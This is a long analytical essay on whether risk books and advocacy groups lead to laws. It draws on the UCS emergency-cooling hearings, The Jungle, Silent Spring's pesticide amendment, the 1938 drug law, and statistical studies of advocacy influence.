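In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on an electrically heated model core nine inches long. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break that had caused the loss of coolant. The tests cast doubt on the methods engineers were using to predict that emergency cooling would work. They did not show that it would fail in a power plant, because a real core was 144 inches long and differed from the model in other ways. The AEC tried to keep the results quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it, until The Washington Post reported them on its front page in May 1971.

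In June the AEC issued interim criteria for emergency cooling without waiting for its own task force to finish its study. The most important one limited the temperature of the cladding, the metal tubes that hold the fuel, to 2,300°F in an accident. Hot cladding becomes brittle, and if it shattered, the core could collapse into a mass that water could not get through. Walker (1992), in *Containing the Atom*, attributes the hurry mainly to politics: more than fifty plants were waiting for permits or licences, and the AEC was about to face hearings in Congress. Walker worked as the historian of the NRC, the AEC's successor, which gives his criticism some weight.

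UCS replied with two reports. The first, in July 1971, concluded that emergency cooling was "likely to fail" in an accident and called for a halt to new operating licences. The second, three months later, criticized the interim criteria in detail. Kendall, Ford and their colleagues argued that the 2,300°F limit was too high and that the computer programs used to predict the cooling were inadequate. They also objected to the assumption that the fuel would keep its shape.

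The July report contained no new information about the cooling systems, as Walker points out, but journalists could understand it, and the network television news covered it. Risk books often draw attention in the same way to research that specialists already know. The freelance writers Richard Curtis and Elizabeth Hogan had published a risk book on nuclear power in 1969, but UCS did not grow out of it.

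Some government scientists privately shared the group's technical doubts. Experiments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which worked for the AEC, had found that cladding became significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, or after 35 minutes at 1,950°F. William Cottrell, who directed nuclear safety research there, told the AEC that his staff doubted whether the 2,300°F limit would always prevent such brittleness. Neither he nor his staff endorsed the UCS reports' language about a peacetime catastrophe.

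### The hearings of 1972 and 1973

In November 1971 the AEC ordered a single national hearing on its emergency cooling criteria because it did not want to argue the issue at every new plant. Opponents were already raising it in individual cases. At the hearing on the Indian Point II reactor in New York State, their lawyer, Anthony Roisman, brought in Ford to help him cross-examine the witnesses, according to the transcript published by the NRC. That December the Indian Point licensing board said it did not have enough information about emergency cooling to grant a licence.

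The national hearing opened in January 1972 before a board of three AEC employees. The AEC went beyond the usual written comments and let the participants question one another's witnesses and see the documents they relied on. The participants included the AEC's regulatory staff, the four American reactor manufacturers, eighteen utilities and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups called the Consolidated National Intervenors. *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (Ford and Kendall, 1974) describes UCS as the coalition's "technical arm".

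The coalition drew its material from more than 50,000 pages released by the AEC staff, including internal memoranda, early drafts of the staff's testimony and its consultants' comments on those drafts. The coalition could see from these papers where the experts had disagreed, and it spent more than 50 of the first 122 hearing days questioning them about it.

The AEC staff supported its position with thirteen of its own witnesses, along with five from Oak Ridge and seven from Aerojet Nuclear, a contractor. Some of the Oak Ridge and Aerojet witnesses disagreed, at least initially, with the staff's technical views. Two members of the AEC's own staff also largely disagreed, and their views went into the record. According to notes of an internal discussion, also published by the NRC, a Dr. Rosen said that the computer programs could not predict what would happen after a large pipe break.

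The scientists had these doubts before anyone from UCS questioned them. The hearings put the doubts on the public record and in front-page headlines while the AEC was telling the public that the cooling was reliable. Ford and Kendall called the hearings a "watershed" because no earlier hearings had let the public examine how the AEC made its safety policy.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC)'s *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973) treats the disagreements as ordinary "shadings of technical opinion" on a complex subject, and dismisses the coalition's complaints of unfair procedure as too vague to answer. The coalition had wanted all fifteen members of the AEC's independent advisory committee on reactor safety to testify, but the AEC allowed only written questions. The committee replied that some parts of the analysis had not yet been proven to err on the side of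 safety, but that reactors of current design could run without undue risk.

In April 1973 the AEC staff nevertheless proposed stricter criteria. Citing experiments in the hearing record, they wanted to lower the temperature limit from 2,300°F to 2,200°F and limit how much of the cladding could oxidize. Companies would have to include the swelling and bursting of fuel rods in their calculations, which related to the UCS objection about the fuel's shape. Owners of operating plants would have four months to redo their calculations and, if necessary, change how they ran their reactors. The AEC announced its final rule that December, after about 135 days of hearings and 22,000 pages of transcript. The NRC's history calls the changes to the interim criteria "small but important".

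UCS did not get the halt in licensing. Eleven nuclear plants were operating in the spring of 1971, and by the end of 1973, 37 were operating or had just received licences.

The group was right that there was little evidence that emergency cooling would work, but it didn't have enough evidence to claim that the systems would probably fail. Walker writes that the technical problems eventually proved solvable with time, money and effort. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 happened in a different way. A valve stuck open and let the coolant out. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misunderstood what was happening and reduced it to a trickle, and about half the core melted.

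The hearing could not have examined such a sequence closely, because the AEC had ruled that the causes and likelihood of a loss of coolant were outside the hearing's scope. The coalition had objected to both rulings. The Federation of American Scientists (1975) summarized an outside study that similarly criticized licensing for examining "highly stylized accidents" in too much detail and other possibilities too little. To that extent, UCS was arguing within limits that the AEC had set.

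### Borrowing Ralph Nader's audience

Kendall and Ford were disappointed by how little coverage their warnings got during the hearings, so in November 1972 they asked Nader to join them. He had not actively opposed nuclear power before, but within weeks he told about 3 million viewers of *The Dick Cavett Show* that its risks were not worth the benefit.

On January 3, 1973, Nader, Kendall and Ford held a press conference for about forty reporters. They asked the government to stop work on plants in the early stages of construction until it had resolved the safety questions, and to cut the power of other plants by as much as half. The trade magazine *Nuclear Industry* wrote that Nader gave the group's demands a degree of publicity that Kendall and Ford "could not achieve on their own".

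This weakens UCS as a counterexample to the idea that risk books matter. It was founded and learned its subject without a book, but when it wanted the public's attention it turned to Ralph Nader, who had written *Unsafe at Any Speed*. However, the hearings were already ten months old when he joined, and the government scientists' doubts rested on technical evidence he had no part in producing.

The group also helped reporters directly. In the mid-1970s Kendall and Ford used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain documents showing that the AEC had covered up technical failures. Until then, journalists had found it hard to challenge government scientists who said nuclear power was safe. EBSCO credits the resulting stories in The New York Times and elsewhere with tighter regulation.

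### Did the hearings bring about the law of 1974?

On October 11, 1974, President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act, which abolished the AEC. *Atomic fission* (Boyle and Wellock, 2025) describes how the act divided the agency in two. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and development. Both opened in January 1975.

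The core cooling dispute strengthened the case for separating the AEC's jobs of regulating and promoting nuclear power. Critics had long complained that the AEC could not police an industry it was supposed to promote. In this dispute, it had hidden awkward test results and rushed out a rule to avoid delaying new plants, and its own experts had then disagreed with it in public. According to the NRC's history, the hearings further damaged the AEC's credibility.

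But the AEC had many other troubles. People had proposed splitting it soon after the 1954 act, and by 1971 it was also in disputes over the hot water that plants released into rivers, low-level radiation, and its plan to bury nuclear waste in a Kansas salt mine. That July a federal court ruled that the agency's review of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland made "a mockery" of the new environmental law. In October, before the hearings began, the AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, told the industry that the agency should act as a referee and no longer fight the industry's battles.

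The immediate reason for the law was the energy crisis. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, Nixon asked Congress for an agency that could concentrate on licensing nuclear plants and presumably do it faster. He and Ford also wanted to combine the government's scattered energy research. The act therefore had support from both people who wanted more reactors and people who wanted fewer.

UCS probably helped make a separate safety agency seem necessary, but Congress would very likely have reorganized energy policy in 1974 without the group. UCS played a larger role in the cooling rule, where its coalition did much of the questioning and the staff used evidence from the same record to tighten the limits.

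The new commission kept the AEC's licensing and rulemaking duties but no longer had to promote nuclear power. It also inherited the AEC's large study of accident risks. In November 1974, UCS and the Sierra Club had told the AEC that the study seriously underestimated the danger (Gruss 1974, *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report*). Other experts inside and outside the NRC criticized the study too. In January 1979, two months before Three Mile Island, the commission withdrew its full endorsement of the study's executive summary.

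### Suing the new regulator

In the 1980s UCS went to court to stop the NRC from weakening its procedures and standards. After the Three Mile Island accident, the commission had required a full-scale emergency exercise at each new plant in the year before the plant began running at full power. In 1982 it decided that licensing hearings need not consider how the exercise had gone, because it wanted to hold exercises closer to a plant's opening without keeping the hearing open for them.

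UCS argued that this change took away a right granted by the Atomic Energy Act, and the D.C. Circuit agreed in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1984). Judge Patricia Wald reasoned that the public was entitled to a hearing on the exercises because the NRC itself relied on them in deciding whether to grant a licence, and the court struck down the change. She supported her point about public participation by citing the Environmental Defense Fund's 1971 victory over DDT, so that group's lawsuit helped another advocacy group thirteen years later.

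The second case concerned backfitting, or requiring the owner of a licensed plant to add safety features. In 1985 the NRC decided to order backfits only if the safety gain was substantial and justified the cost, with some exceptions. UCS argued that the law never allowed the commission to consider cost.

In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), the D.C. Circuit gave each side part of what it wanted. Judge Abner Mikva held that the commission must ignore cost when it decides what "adequate protection" of the public requires and when it enforces that level, but may weigh cost when it considers making plants safer than that. The court threw out the rule because the commission's explanation of it did not clearly separate the two situations.

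The NRC issued a new version of the rule in 1988 that stated the distinction explicitly. UCS sued again, arguing that the commission also needed objective criteria for telling necessary safety measures from optional ones. It lost when the D.C. Circuit upheld the new rule in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1989). UCS had established that cost could not lower the basic level of safety, but the NRC still decided what that level was. The court also held in 1988 that UCS could recover attorney fees for its earlier win, according to ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1988). The fee ruling made such suits cheaper for groups with a good case.

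### Members and critics

UCS gained its mass membership after the hearings. It grew from a few hundred members in the mid-1970s to more than 100,000 at one point, and Lochbaum (2013), in *Critique of the Analysis of Safety and Environmental Risks*, put the figure at over 93,000. Much of the growth probably came from direct mail. The group's interests also broadened, and by the mid- to late 1980s arms control took up as much as three-quarters of its budget, mainly because of its campaign against President Reagan's plan for missile defences in space.

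Members gave the group money and wrote to Congress, but they could not have supplied the expertise that won it a hearing in 1972. Only about 20% of them were physical scientists, so critics have called the name misleading and said that UCS cannot speak for the scientific community.

The charge that the group was more anti-nuclear than scientific has some merit. Kendall favoured gradually phasing out nuclear power, not just making reactors safer, and the AEC staff and Oak Ridge researchers whom Walker studied avoided the alarming language of the 1971 reports. The group was also criticised on issues other than reactors. John Marburger, President George W. Bush's science adviser and a frequent target of the group, called many of its statements "perverse oversimplifications" and thought it "hard, maybe impossible, for an advocacy organization to be entirely science-based".

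Kendall answered that the group was careful to make clear who its supporters were and circulated its statements among scientists before publishing them. He accepted that research itself must remain neutral, but said that when science creates a technical problem for society, scientists are the best people to address it and "have an obligation to do so".

His own conduct supports him to some extent. Nader held a three-day conference of nuclear critics in November 1974 and demanded that the government stop all construction and shut existing plants as fast as possible. Kendall told the same audience that he opposed an immediate moratorium, and people groaned. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate in physics and one of nuclear power's most prominent defenders, thought its critics were badly mistaken about energy, but in 1984 he joined Kendall, Gottfried and the physicist Richard Garwin in writing the UCS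 report against missile defence in space.

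## Have risk books produced laws without a new organization?

Risk books have led to laws several times before anyone founded a group to press for them. Examples include the car safety law of 1966 and at least two earlier laws. Women's clubs and a government chemist had campaigned for a food law for years before Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* helped them get one in 1906. After *Silent Spring*, officials and a Senate subcommittee did most of the work on a pesticide amendment that became law in 1964. Two consumer books from 1927 and 1933 are harder to classify. Their authors started organizations, but Congress passed the law they wanted only after a medicine had killed about a hundred people.

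### The Jungle and the food laws of 1906

Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* came out as a book in February 1906, and President Theodore Roosevelt signed both the Meat Inspection Act and the Food and Drugs Act on June 30. The novel is not a typical risk book, since it is fiction and mainly about the misery of immigrant workers in Chicago's meatpacking plants. Readers cared more about what the plants were doing to the meat. Klein's History.com article lists some of the details that disgusted them, including rotten beef doctored with chemicals and dead rats in the sausage.

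The novel deserves much of the credit for the meat law. Roosevelt sent investigators to Chicago, and they confirmed the conditions Sinclair had described. Senator Albert Beveridge of Indiana worked with the Department of Agriculture on a bill, and Roosevelt used the investigators' findings to pressure the packers. The campaign took about four months, so nobody needed an organization to maintain interest in the subject.

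The food and drug law had a much longer history. Swann (2006), in *How Chemists Pushed for Consumer Protection*, counts about a hundred bills in the quarter-century before it passed. Harvey Wiley, who became the Department of Agriculture's chief chemist in 1883, spent much of that time collecting evidence. His office published a ten-part study of adulterated food between 1887 and 1902. He then fed volunteers measured doses of preservatives such as borax and formaldehyde, and a reporter named them the "Poison Squad". Wiley also brought together the General Federation of Women's Clubs, state food officials, and the national associations of doctors and pharmacists. *Collier's* magazine helped him by publishing ten articles on fraudulent medicines, starting in October 1905.

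The Senate passed the food and drug bill on February 21, 1906, a few days before *The Jungle* went on sale. A socialist weekly had serialized the novel in 1905, but the national outcry began only after the book came out. That probably hurried the House, which passed the bill in June. Swann thinks the law owed as much to Wiley's persistence as to the journalists. He was the historian of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which grew out of Wiley's bureau, so he may favour Wiley, but the dates support his view.

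Wiley's coalition did most of what a new advocacy organization would have done, and its member groups had existed for years. This case is therefore evidence that a risk book can lead to laws without a new organization, but not that it can do so without any organization. The two laws did nothing for the packinghouse workers, whom Sinclair had meant to help. A book whose author has no organization may end up helping whichever campaign is ready to use it.

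Wiley's bureau also enforced the law. It had 28 inspectors in the field by June 1907, and over the life of the law the government published more than 31,000 notices of action against products. But fines were often not much more than $50, and some firms treated them as a licence fee. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the law did not cover false claims about what a medicine could cure. Congress responded in 1912 by banning claims that were both false and fraudulent, but fraud was hard to prove. The government later prosecuted the maker of Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed for diabetics, and lost even though it showed that patients were dying while they took Banbar instead of insulin.

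Congress left these gaps open for more than twenty years. David Cavers, a law professor who helped draft a replacement, wrote in 1939 that successive administrations had ignored critics of the act (Cavers, *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*). A permanent group that watched the agency full time might have got the law fixed sooner. The women's clubs were there throughout, but they had many other causes.

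### The pesticide amendment of 1964

Under the pesticide law of 1947, a company could sell a product even if the Department of Agriculture had refused to register it. The company registered it "under protest", and the government then had to take the company to court. Congress ended this practice in May 1964, less than twenty months after *Silent Spring* came out and before the Environmental Defense Fund existed.

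The government took up the issue before the book was published. In August 1962, after *The New Yorker* had serialized parts of it, a reporter asked President Kennedy whether officials would look more closely at pesticides, and he said they already were. On May 15, 1963, the President's Science Advisory Committee published *Use of Pesticides*. The committee recommended ending registration under protest and said the goal should be to eliminate persistent toxic pesticides.

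Senator Abraham Ribicoff, whose later hearings on car safety brought in Ralph Nader, also ran the hearings on pesticides. He announced them on April 4, 1963, the day after CBS broadcast a documentary about the book, according to Environment & Society Portal's *The US Federal Government Responds*. They opened the day after the science advisers reported. In testimony to Congress that month, released by the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (1963), Secretary of the Interior Stewart Udall said Carson had "awakened the Nation". Secretary of Agriculture Orville Freeman told Ribicoff's subcommittee that he strongly supported ending registration under protest, according to the U.S. Senate transcript. Carson testified on June 4. An agriculture subcommittee heard evidence on the bill in September, and President Johnson signed it the following May.

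The amendment, *Public Law 88-305* (1964), ended every existing registration under protest at once. A company refused registration could ask for a committee of experts chosen by the National Academy of Sciences, or for a public hearing, but it could not sell the product in the meantime. The act's clause on court review later gave the Environmental Defense Fund standing in the DDT case.

Sympathetic officials could do this without an organization behind them partly because the change suited them. It stopped companies from overruling the Department of Agriculture, and it cost farmers nothing if they used approved products. Officials moved much more slowly on the science advisers' larger goal, which would have meant withdrawing chemicals that the department had approved and farmers relied on. The order against DDT came nine years after the advisers' report, and only after the Environmental Defense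 Fund had sued repeatedly.

Carson's admirers did start a group, but too late to affect the amendment. Readers had sent her more requests for advice than she could handle. After she died in April 1964, her friends and colleagues set up the Rachel Carson Trust for the Living Environment, incorporated in 1965. The encyclopedia entry *Rachel Carson Council*, which uses the trust's later name, says they wanted to keep the public informed about chemical contamination. Shirley Briggs, a close friend of Carson's, ran the trust without pay, and it became a clearing house for information on pesticides.

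The Rachel Carson Trust had the author's name, her friends and a public that was already writing in. The Environmental Defense Fund had none of these, but it sued, while the trust mainly answered questions. The trust was not among the four groups that petitioned the government to cancel DDT in 1969. Founding an organization in an author's memory evidently does little to turn a book into law unless the organization takes on some of the steps, such as suing or petitioning.

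### Consumer groups and the law of 1938

*Your Money's Worth* (1927), by Stuart Chase and the engineer Frederick Schlink, described how much money Americans were wasting on badly made and dishonestly advertised goods. It sold well, and Schlink soon set up Consumers' Research, which tested products and sent the results to subscribers. Consumers' Research fits Olson's theory of groups better than Zero Population Growth does, because subscribers paid for ratings they could not easily get elsewhere, and Schlink could also use the organization to campaign.

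Schlink and Arthur Kallet, another engineer and a member of the Consumers' Research board, then wrote *100,000,000 Guinea Pigs* (1933), about dangerous foods, drugs and cosmetics. In the FDA's oral history *Arthur Kallet Interview* (1968), Kallet said he had suggested the book partly because a change of jobs had left him time to write. He and Schlink took most of their evidence from medical and trade journals and government notices. Kallet conceded that they had exaggerated in places, but thought the situation was on the whole worse than they had described.

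Kallet believed that *100,000,000 Guinea Pigs* "triggered the whole effort" to replace the 1906 law. Cavers credits Rexford Tugwell, the Assistant Secretary of Agriculture, who knew both the books and their authors. Tugwell asked the head of the FDA whether the critics were right, was told that they were, and got President Roosevelt's permission to revise the law. The accounts are compatible, since the book could have prompted an official who had the power to act. But Consumers' Research had no part in drafting the bill. Cavers and the other drafters began work in March 1933. Senator Royal Copeland of New York, who later admitted that he had not read all of the bill, introduced it that June.

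The bill then took five years to pass. The food, drug and cosmetics industries each had companies in nearly every congressional district, and publishers worried about losing advertising. *The New York Times* seems to have put the bill on its front page only once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. The FDA could not legally spend money to influence Congress, so it exhibited products it had no power to stop, including an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman. A reporter who saw the display with Eleanor Roosevelt called it the "American Chamber of Horrors", according to the FDA's *The American Chamber of Horrors*. Ruth deForest Lamb, who ran the agency's educational work, took leave to write a risk book with the same title and dedicated it to the women's organizations backing the bill.

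Consumers' Research was a difficult ally. At the first hearing, in December 1933, Kallet demanded that Copeland step down as chairman because a yeast company was paying him to give health talks on the radio. Copeland was giving the talks, but Cavers saw no sign that he was sabotaging his own bill, and thought that overwork on it had shortened his life. When the drafters softened the bill to reduce opposition, Consumers' Research said they had "emasculated" it. Cavers thought this accusation did damage, because liberals who might have fought later and worse changes gave up on the bill. The women's organizations were disappointed too, but they worked harder.

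Kallet thought the women's groups had accepted too many changes, and that the law might have been stronger if they had been equally militant. Neither man is a neutral judge of this. But Kallet also said that almost nobody else had spoken for consumers, and that the law would have been worse without the women's groups. When the interviewer asked whether his own groups could take credit for any specific provision, he said no. He thought they had helped stop the bill from getting worse, but added, "I'm not even sure of that." I find this fairly convincing because it went against his interest to say it.

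The consumer movement also split in the middle of the campaign. In 1935 Schlink fired several employees who were trying to organize a union, and the staff went on strike with Kallet's support. The National Labor Relations Board ordered Schlink to reinstate the strikers, but he refused, and in 1936 they and Kallet started Consumers Union. Kallet had the impression that Consumers' Research did little for the bill after that. Consumers Union drafted rival bills for friendly congressmen, mainly to educate people, and did not expect them to pass.

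By the summer of 1937 the Senate had passed two versions of Copeland's bill, and neither had become law. The first died in 1936, when the House voted 190 to 70 against letting the FDA police advertising that affected health. The second had been in a House committee since March.

### What the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths changed

In the autumn of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a valuable new drug for infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze, and had checked the mixture only for appearance, flavour and fragrance. Cavers put the deaths at between 73 and just over 90. A later medical article, *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995), counts 105. Selling the product was illegal only because the company had called it an "elixir", which meant that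 it should contain alcohol. The false label allowed the FDA to act, and it tracked down almost all of the remaining supply.

Congress responded to the deaths by requiring companies to satisfy the government that a new drug was safe before they sold it. Consumers' Research had wanted a stronger law for years and had asked the government to approve medicines for both safety and effectiveness. An early draft of the 1933 bill had apparently included a registration rule for new drugs until congressmen advised the drafters to drop it. Congress added an effectiveness requirement only in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly abroad. Deaths had also prompted Congress to act in 1848, when it restricted drug imports after people blamed bad medicines for heavy losses among American troops in Mexico.

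It is less clear that the poisonings were the reason a law passed at all. Kallet thought they triggered its passage, and Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, writes that most of the arguments had been settled by 1937 but Congress had stalled. Cavers thought there had seldom been reason to doubt that some law would pass, and credited the deaths directly only with the new-drug clause. The deaths probably made the law pass sooner, though it still took about eight more months and some opposition remained.

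In the spring of 1938, apple growers who disliked limits on insecticide residues persuaded the House committee to let any of more than 80 district courts block an FDA regulation. The Secretary of Agriculture, Henry Wallace, wrote that keeping the old law would be better than passing the bill with this provision. Consumer groups protested more than they had at any earlier change, but the House passed the bill with the provision on June 1. Negotiators for the two chambers then weakened the provision, and Roosevelt signed the law on June 25. Wallace's objections may have mattered as much as the protests. Still, in *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug*, Junod (2018), also an FDA historian, describes the women's groups as critical to keeping the consumer provisions.

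The disaster therefore did one of an organization's jobs very well by making the public and Congress pay attention when the press would not. But it could not draft a bill or defend one. Copeland and the FDA already had a nearly finished bill to which Congress could add the new clause, and somebody had to defend the rest of the text in June. If the poisonings had come in 1932, before anyone had drafted a bill, Congress might well have passed a narrow law on new drugs and left the other gaps open.

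The consumer groups may have mattered more after 1938 than before. Consumers Union outlived the campaign, and in 1970 it helped Nader pay for the Center for Auto Safety.

### Limits of these cases

Several risk books have led to laws without a new organization, so a new organization is not always necessary. These cases are weak evidence of how often a new group makes the difference, because people remember *The Jungle* and *Silent Spring* partly because laws followed, and have mostly forgotten the warning books that produced neither a group nor a law. Some of those forgotten books might have succeeded with an organization behind them.

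The cases also overlap. Ribicoff's subcommittee held important hearings before both the pesticide amendment and the car safety law, when presidents from his own party wanted new regulation. Women's organizations and the same federal agency backed both food laws. Only the pesticide amendment and the car safety law, passed two years apart, come close to having had no advocacy organization behind them, and a less receptive Congress might have ignored both books.

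Nobody can know how a well-funded group lobbying for Carson would have affected the 1964 amendment. It might have pressed Congress to deal with DDT in the amendment, eight years before the EPA did. It might also have provoked farmers and the Department of Agriculture into opposing a bill that passed fairly easily without such a group.

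## What do systematic studies say about advocacy organizations' effect on laws?

Studies covering many laws suggest that advocacy organizations are better at getting Congress to hold hearings on a subject than at getting bills passed. Researchers disagree about their effect on passage. Historians credit interest groups of all kinds with helping to bring about more than half of the major American laws since 1945, while a study of randomly chosen lobbying issues found that most efforts to change policy failed. Both findings can be true, because one set of researchers started from laws that had passed and the other from issues lobbyists were working on.

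Counting many cases reduces the bias towards famous successes, but a count can still mislead about what a group caused.

### How a useless group can look effective

Suppose writers publish warning books about 100 dangers, and half of the dangers alarm the public. Alarm makes people more likely to start advocacy groups and Congress more likely to pass laws. Suppose also that the groups have no effect, and Congress legislates on 50% of the alarming dangers and 10% of the others whether or not a group exists.

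| | Dangers with a group | Laws on these | Dangers without a group | Laws on these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public alarmed | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Public not alarmed | 10 | 1 | 40 | 4 |
| Total | 50 | 21 | 50 | 9 |

Public alarm produces both advocacy groups and laws, a problem statisticians call confounding. It accounts for the whole difference in the totals, where 42% of the dangers with a group have laws and 18% of those without, so that difference is not evidence that founding a group makes a law more likely. Comparing alarming dangers only with each other removes the problem, and the rate is then 50% with or without a group, but this requires a measure of alarm. Pollsters seldom asked about the environment before 1970, so researchers have had to piece together a measure from scattered surveys.

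The historical record can make the same ineffective groups look even more successful. Groups that fail tend to fold, and few people write about them, which creates survivorship bias. If 24 of the 29 groups that got no law are forgotten, a historian will find 26 groups, 21 of which got a law, for a success rate of 81%. Starting from the laws is also misleading, because 21 of the 30 laws, or 70%, had a group working for them.

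Laws can also lead people to form advocacy groups. Walker's survey found many groups that formed after the major law in their field, and a researcher who ignored the dates would mistake them for evidence that groups produce laws.

### Do groups get hearings or laws?

Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy (2006), in *Where and How Do Movements Matter*, tried to separate these influences for the American environmental movement. They counted the congressional hearings on the environment and the environmental laws passed in each year from 1961 to 1990, and compared these with the number of national environmental organizations in the previous year. The organizations came from a directory that listed 608 over the period. They also counted 482 environmental events in The New York Times, including protests and "institutional" activities such as lawsuits and press conferences. Their regressions also included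 public opinion, news coverage, air pollution, party control and election years, and estimated how each factor was related to hearings and laws when the others stayed the same.

An average year had 67 hearings and 11 laws. The number of organizations grew from 92 to 503, and having more organizations was associated with more hearings in every version of the analysis. In one version that also controlled for the previous year's hearings, the estimates imply that 100 more organizations were associated with about a third more hearings.

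The link to laws was weaker. An extra 100 organizations was associated with about 18% more laws the next year, but this link disappeared once the researchers controlled for the previous year's hearings. Hearings predicted laws quite strongly, with ten more in one year associated with about 20% more laws the next.

This result is consistent with organizations helping to pass laws by getting hearings, because holding the number of hearings constant removes any such effect from the estimate. Johnson and his colleagues suggest that the movement may have influenced laws indirectly, by putting subjects on Congress's agenda. They found no sign that having more organizations helped a bill once its subject was on the agenda.

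Groups plausibly have more influence early in the legislative process because a committee can hold a hearing without committing Congress to anything. Johnson and his colleagues cite a similar finding by King, Cornwall and Dahlin, that the women's suffrage movement got the question onto state legislative agendas but had little effect on whether the laws passed. The 1971 population stabilization resolution likewise got five days of hearings but no vote.

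The figures for the environmental movement are fragile, though. Thirty years is a small sample for separating about ten factors, and several of those factors rose together. The number of organizations had a correlation of 0.83 with the number of hearings, where 1 would mean that they moved in perfect step. Anything else that grew over the period, such as congressional staffs, could produce a similar pattern. Once the researchers included earlier hearings, the estimates also implied that Congress passed fewer environmental laws when the public wanted more government action. This implausible result suggests that the method could not fully separate the factors' effects.

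Hearings may not cause laws either. A committee that has already decided to write a bill normally holds hearings on it, so the hearings may only show that a law was coming.

Election years, which have nothing to do with the movement, were the most dependable predictor of environmental laws. Other things being equal, Congress passed two to three times as many in those years, partly because it finishes most bills in the second year of its two-year term. A group that happened to form the year before an election would therefore look unusually effective.

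### Does protest help?

Researchers who studied the same movement in overlapping years disagree about the effect of protest. Jon Agnone, one of Johnson's co-authors, published a 2007 article on environmental laws between 1960 and 1998. According to Grist's *Where does our power originate*, written by a climate activist, he found that each protest raised the likelihood of a pro-environmental law by 1.2%, while institutional advocacy had limited effect. Protest also increased the influence of public opinion by drawing legislators' attention to what voters wanted.

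University of Washington's *Research shows protests get action on the environment* (2004) reports that in an earlier version of Agnone's work, which covered 406 laws, public opinion on its own seemed to have little impact. By 2007 he credited public opinion with an independent effect, though smaller than that of protest. Such a change between drafts is normal, but it suggests how much these results depend on the years and methods a researcher chooses.

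Olzak and Soule (2009), in *Cross-Cutting Influences of Environmental Protest and Legislation*, found that protest had no direct effect on the passage of laws between 1961 and 1990. Institutional activity did raise the rate of hearings, which agrees with Johnson's results. Protest also increased after periods of more institutional activity, so it is hard to treat the two as rivals.

*Movement organizations, synergistic tactics and environmental public policy* (Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy 2010), the published version of their study, may partly reconcile these findings. It found evidence of a direct effect on laws only when protest and institutional activity were both high. Protesters might make it politically risky for politicians to do nothing, while lobbyists supply a bill that politicians can support. But in the 2006 draft, they tested seven such combinations of factors against both hearings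 and laws on the same 30 years of data, and a few out of fourteen tests can look significant by chance.

The draft also found that protest did less to help laws pass when a Democrat was president or Democrats had a larger majority in Congress. Johnson and his colleagues could not tell whether protest annoys politicians who are already sympathetic or works better against unsympathetic ones.

These studies are weakest on the ordinary work of advocacy organizations. Johnson's newspaper data contain an average of only 12 institutional events a year for the whole national movement. Reporters rarely cover a meeting with a committee's staff or a comment on a draft rule, and Johnson and his colleagues concede that newspapers are more likely to report protests. Agnone also used The New York Times, so his finding that institutional advocacy did little may partly reflect how little of it the paper reported.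 The Grist writer went much further, concluding that over $150 million a year of climate advocacy "will not measurably influence U.S. policy". Agnone's data can't support that conclusion because he did not measure spending.

In *Friends or Foes* (2016), Olzak, Soule and two colleagues followed more than 12,000 individual environmental bills instead of yearly totals. An earlier version of the study, summarized in the blog post *Environmental legislation* (2014), found that sponsors who were strong allies of the movement were significantly less likely to get their bills enacted. Successful sponsors voted closer to the middle of Congress and belonged to the majority party.

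This may not mean that devoted allies are bad at passing laws, since they may introduce more ambitious bills, or introduce some mainly to make a point. Still, a group that wants a law passed would probably benefit from a sponsor whom moderates trust.

### Which groups do historians credit?

Matt Grossmann, a political scientist at Michigan State University, studied historians' accounts of policy change. For *Interest group influence on US policy change* (2012), he collected 268 books and articles, each covering at least ten years of domestic policy between 1945 and 2004. Research assistants listed every policy change that an author considered significant and tried to explain, and recorded whether the explanation mentioned interest groups.

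Historians gave interest groups some of the credit for 385 of the 790 changes on the resulting list. That share was highest for laws.

| Type of change | Number crediting interest groups | Share of that type |
|---|---|---|
| Laws passed by Congress | 279 | 54.8% |
| Presidential orders | 31 | 41.3% |
| Agency rules | 35 | 39.3% |
| Court decisions | 46 | 36.8% |

Historians credited advocacy organizations with over a third of all the changes, more than they credited to businesses or unions. In environmental policy and in civil rights and liberties, they credited interest groups with more than two-thirds of the changes. They rarely attributed a group's success to its money.

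Grossmann's results are not much encouragement to found a new group, however. The historians gave groups the most credit during the Kennedy administration, and less in the 1970s, when the number of advocacy organizations was growing fastest. *Who has a say in Washington* (2014), an article by Grossmann for the Sunlight Foundation, lists the groups named most often as the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions; the NAACP; the US Conference of Mayors; and the American Civil Liberties Union. All represented large or well-established constituencies, and none grew out of a risk book. Grossmann thinks a reputation for speaking for such a constituency may matter more than tactics or resources.

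Grossmann's study is limited because it counted only changes that happened. In the invented example above, groups that achieved nothing were present for 70% of the laws, so a figure of 55% is weak evidence of influence by itself. The historians had better evidence than presence, such as a provision that a lobbyist had written or a policymaker's memory that an endorsement had been decisive. But they seldom examined similar proposals that failed, and they may share a preference for stories with identifiable heroes. Grossmann's assistants agreed on more than 95% of their answers, which shows that they read the books consistently but not that the books were right.

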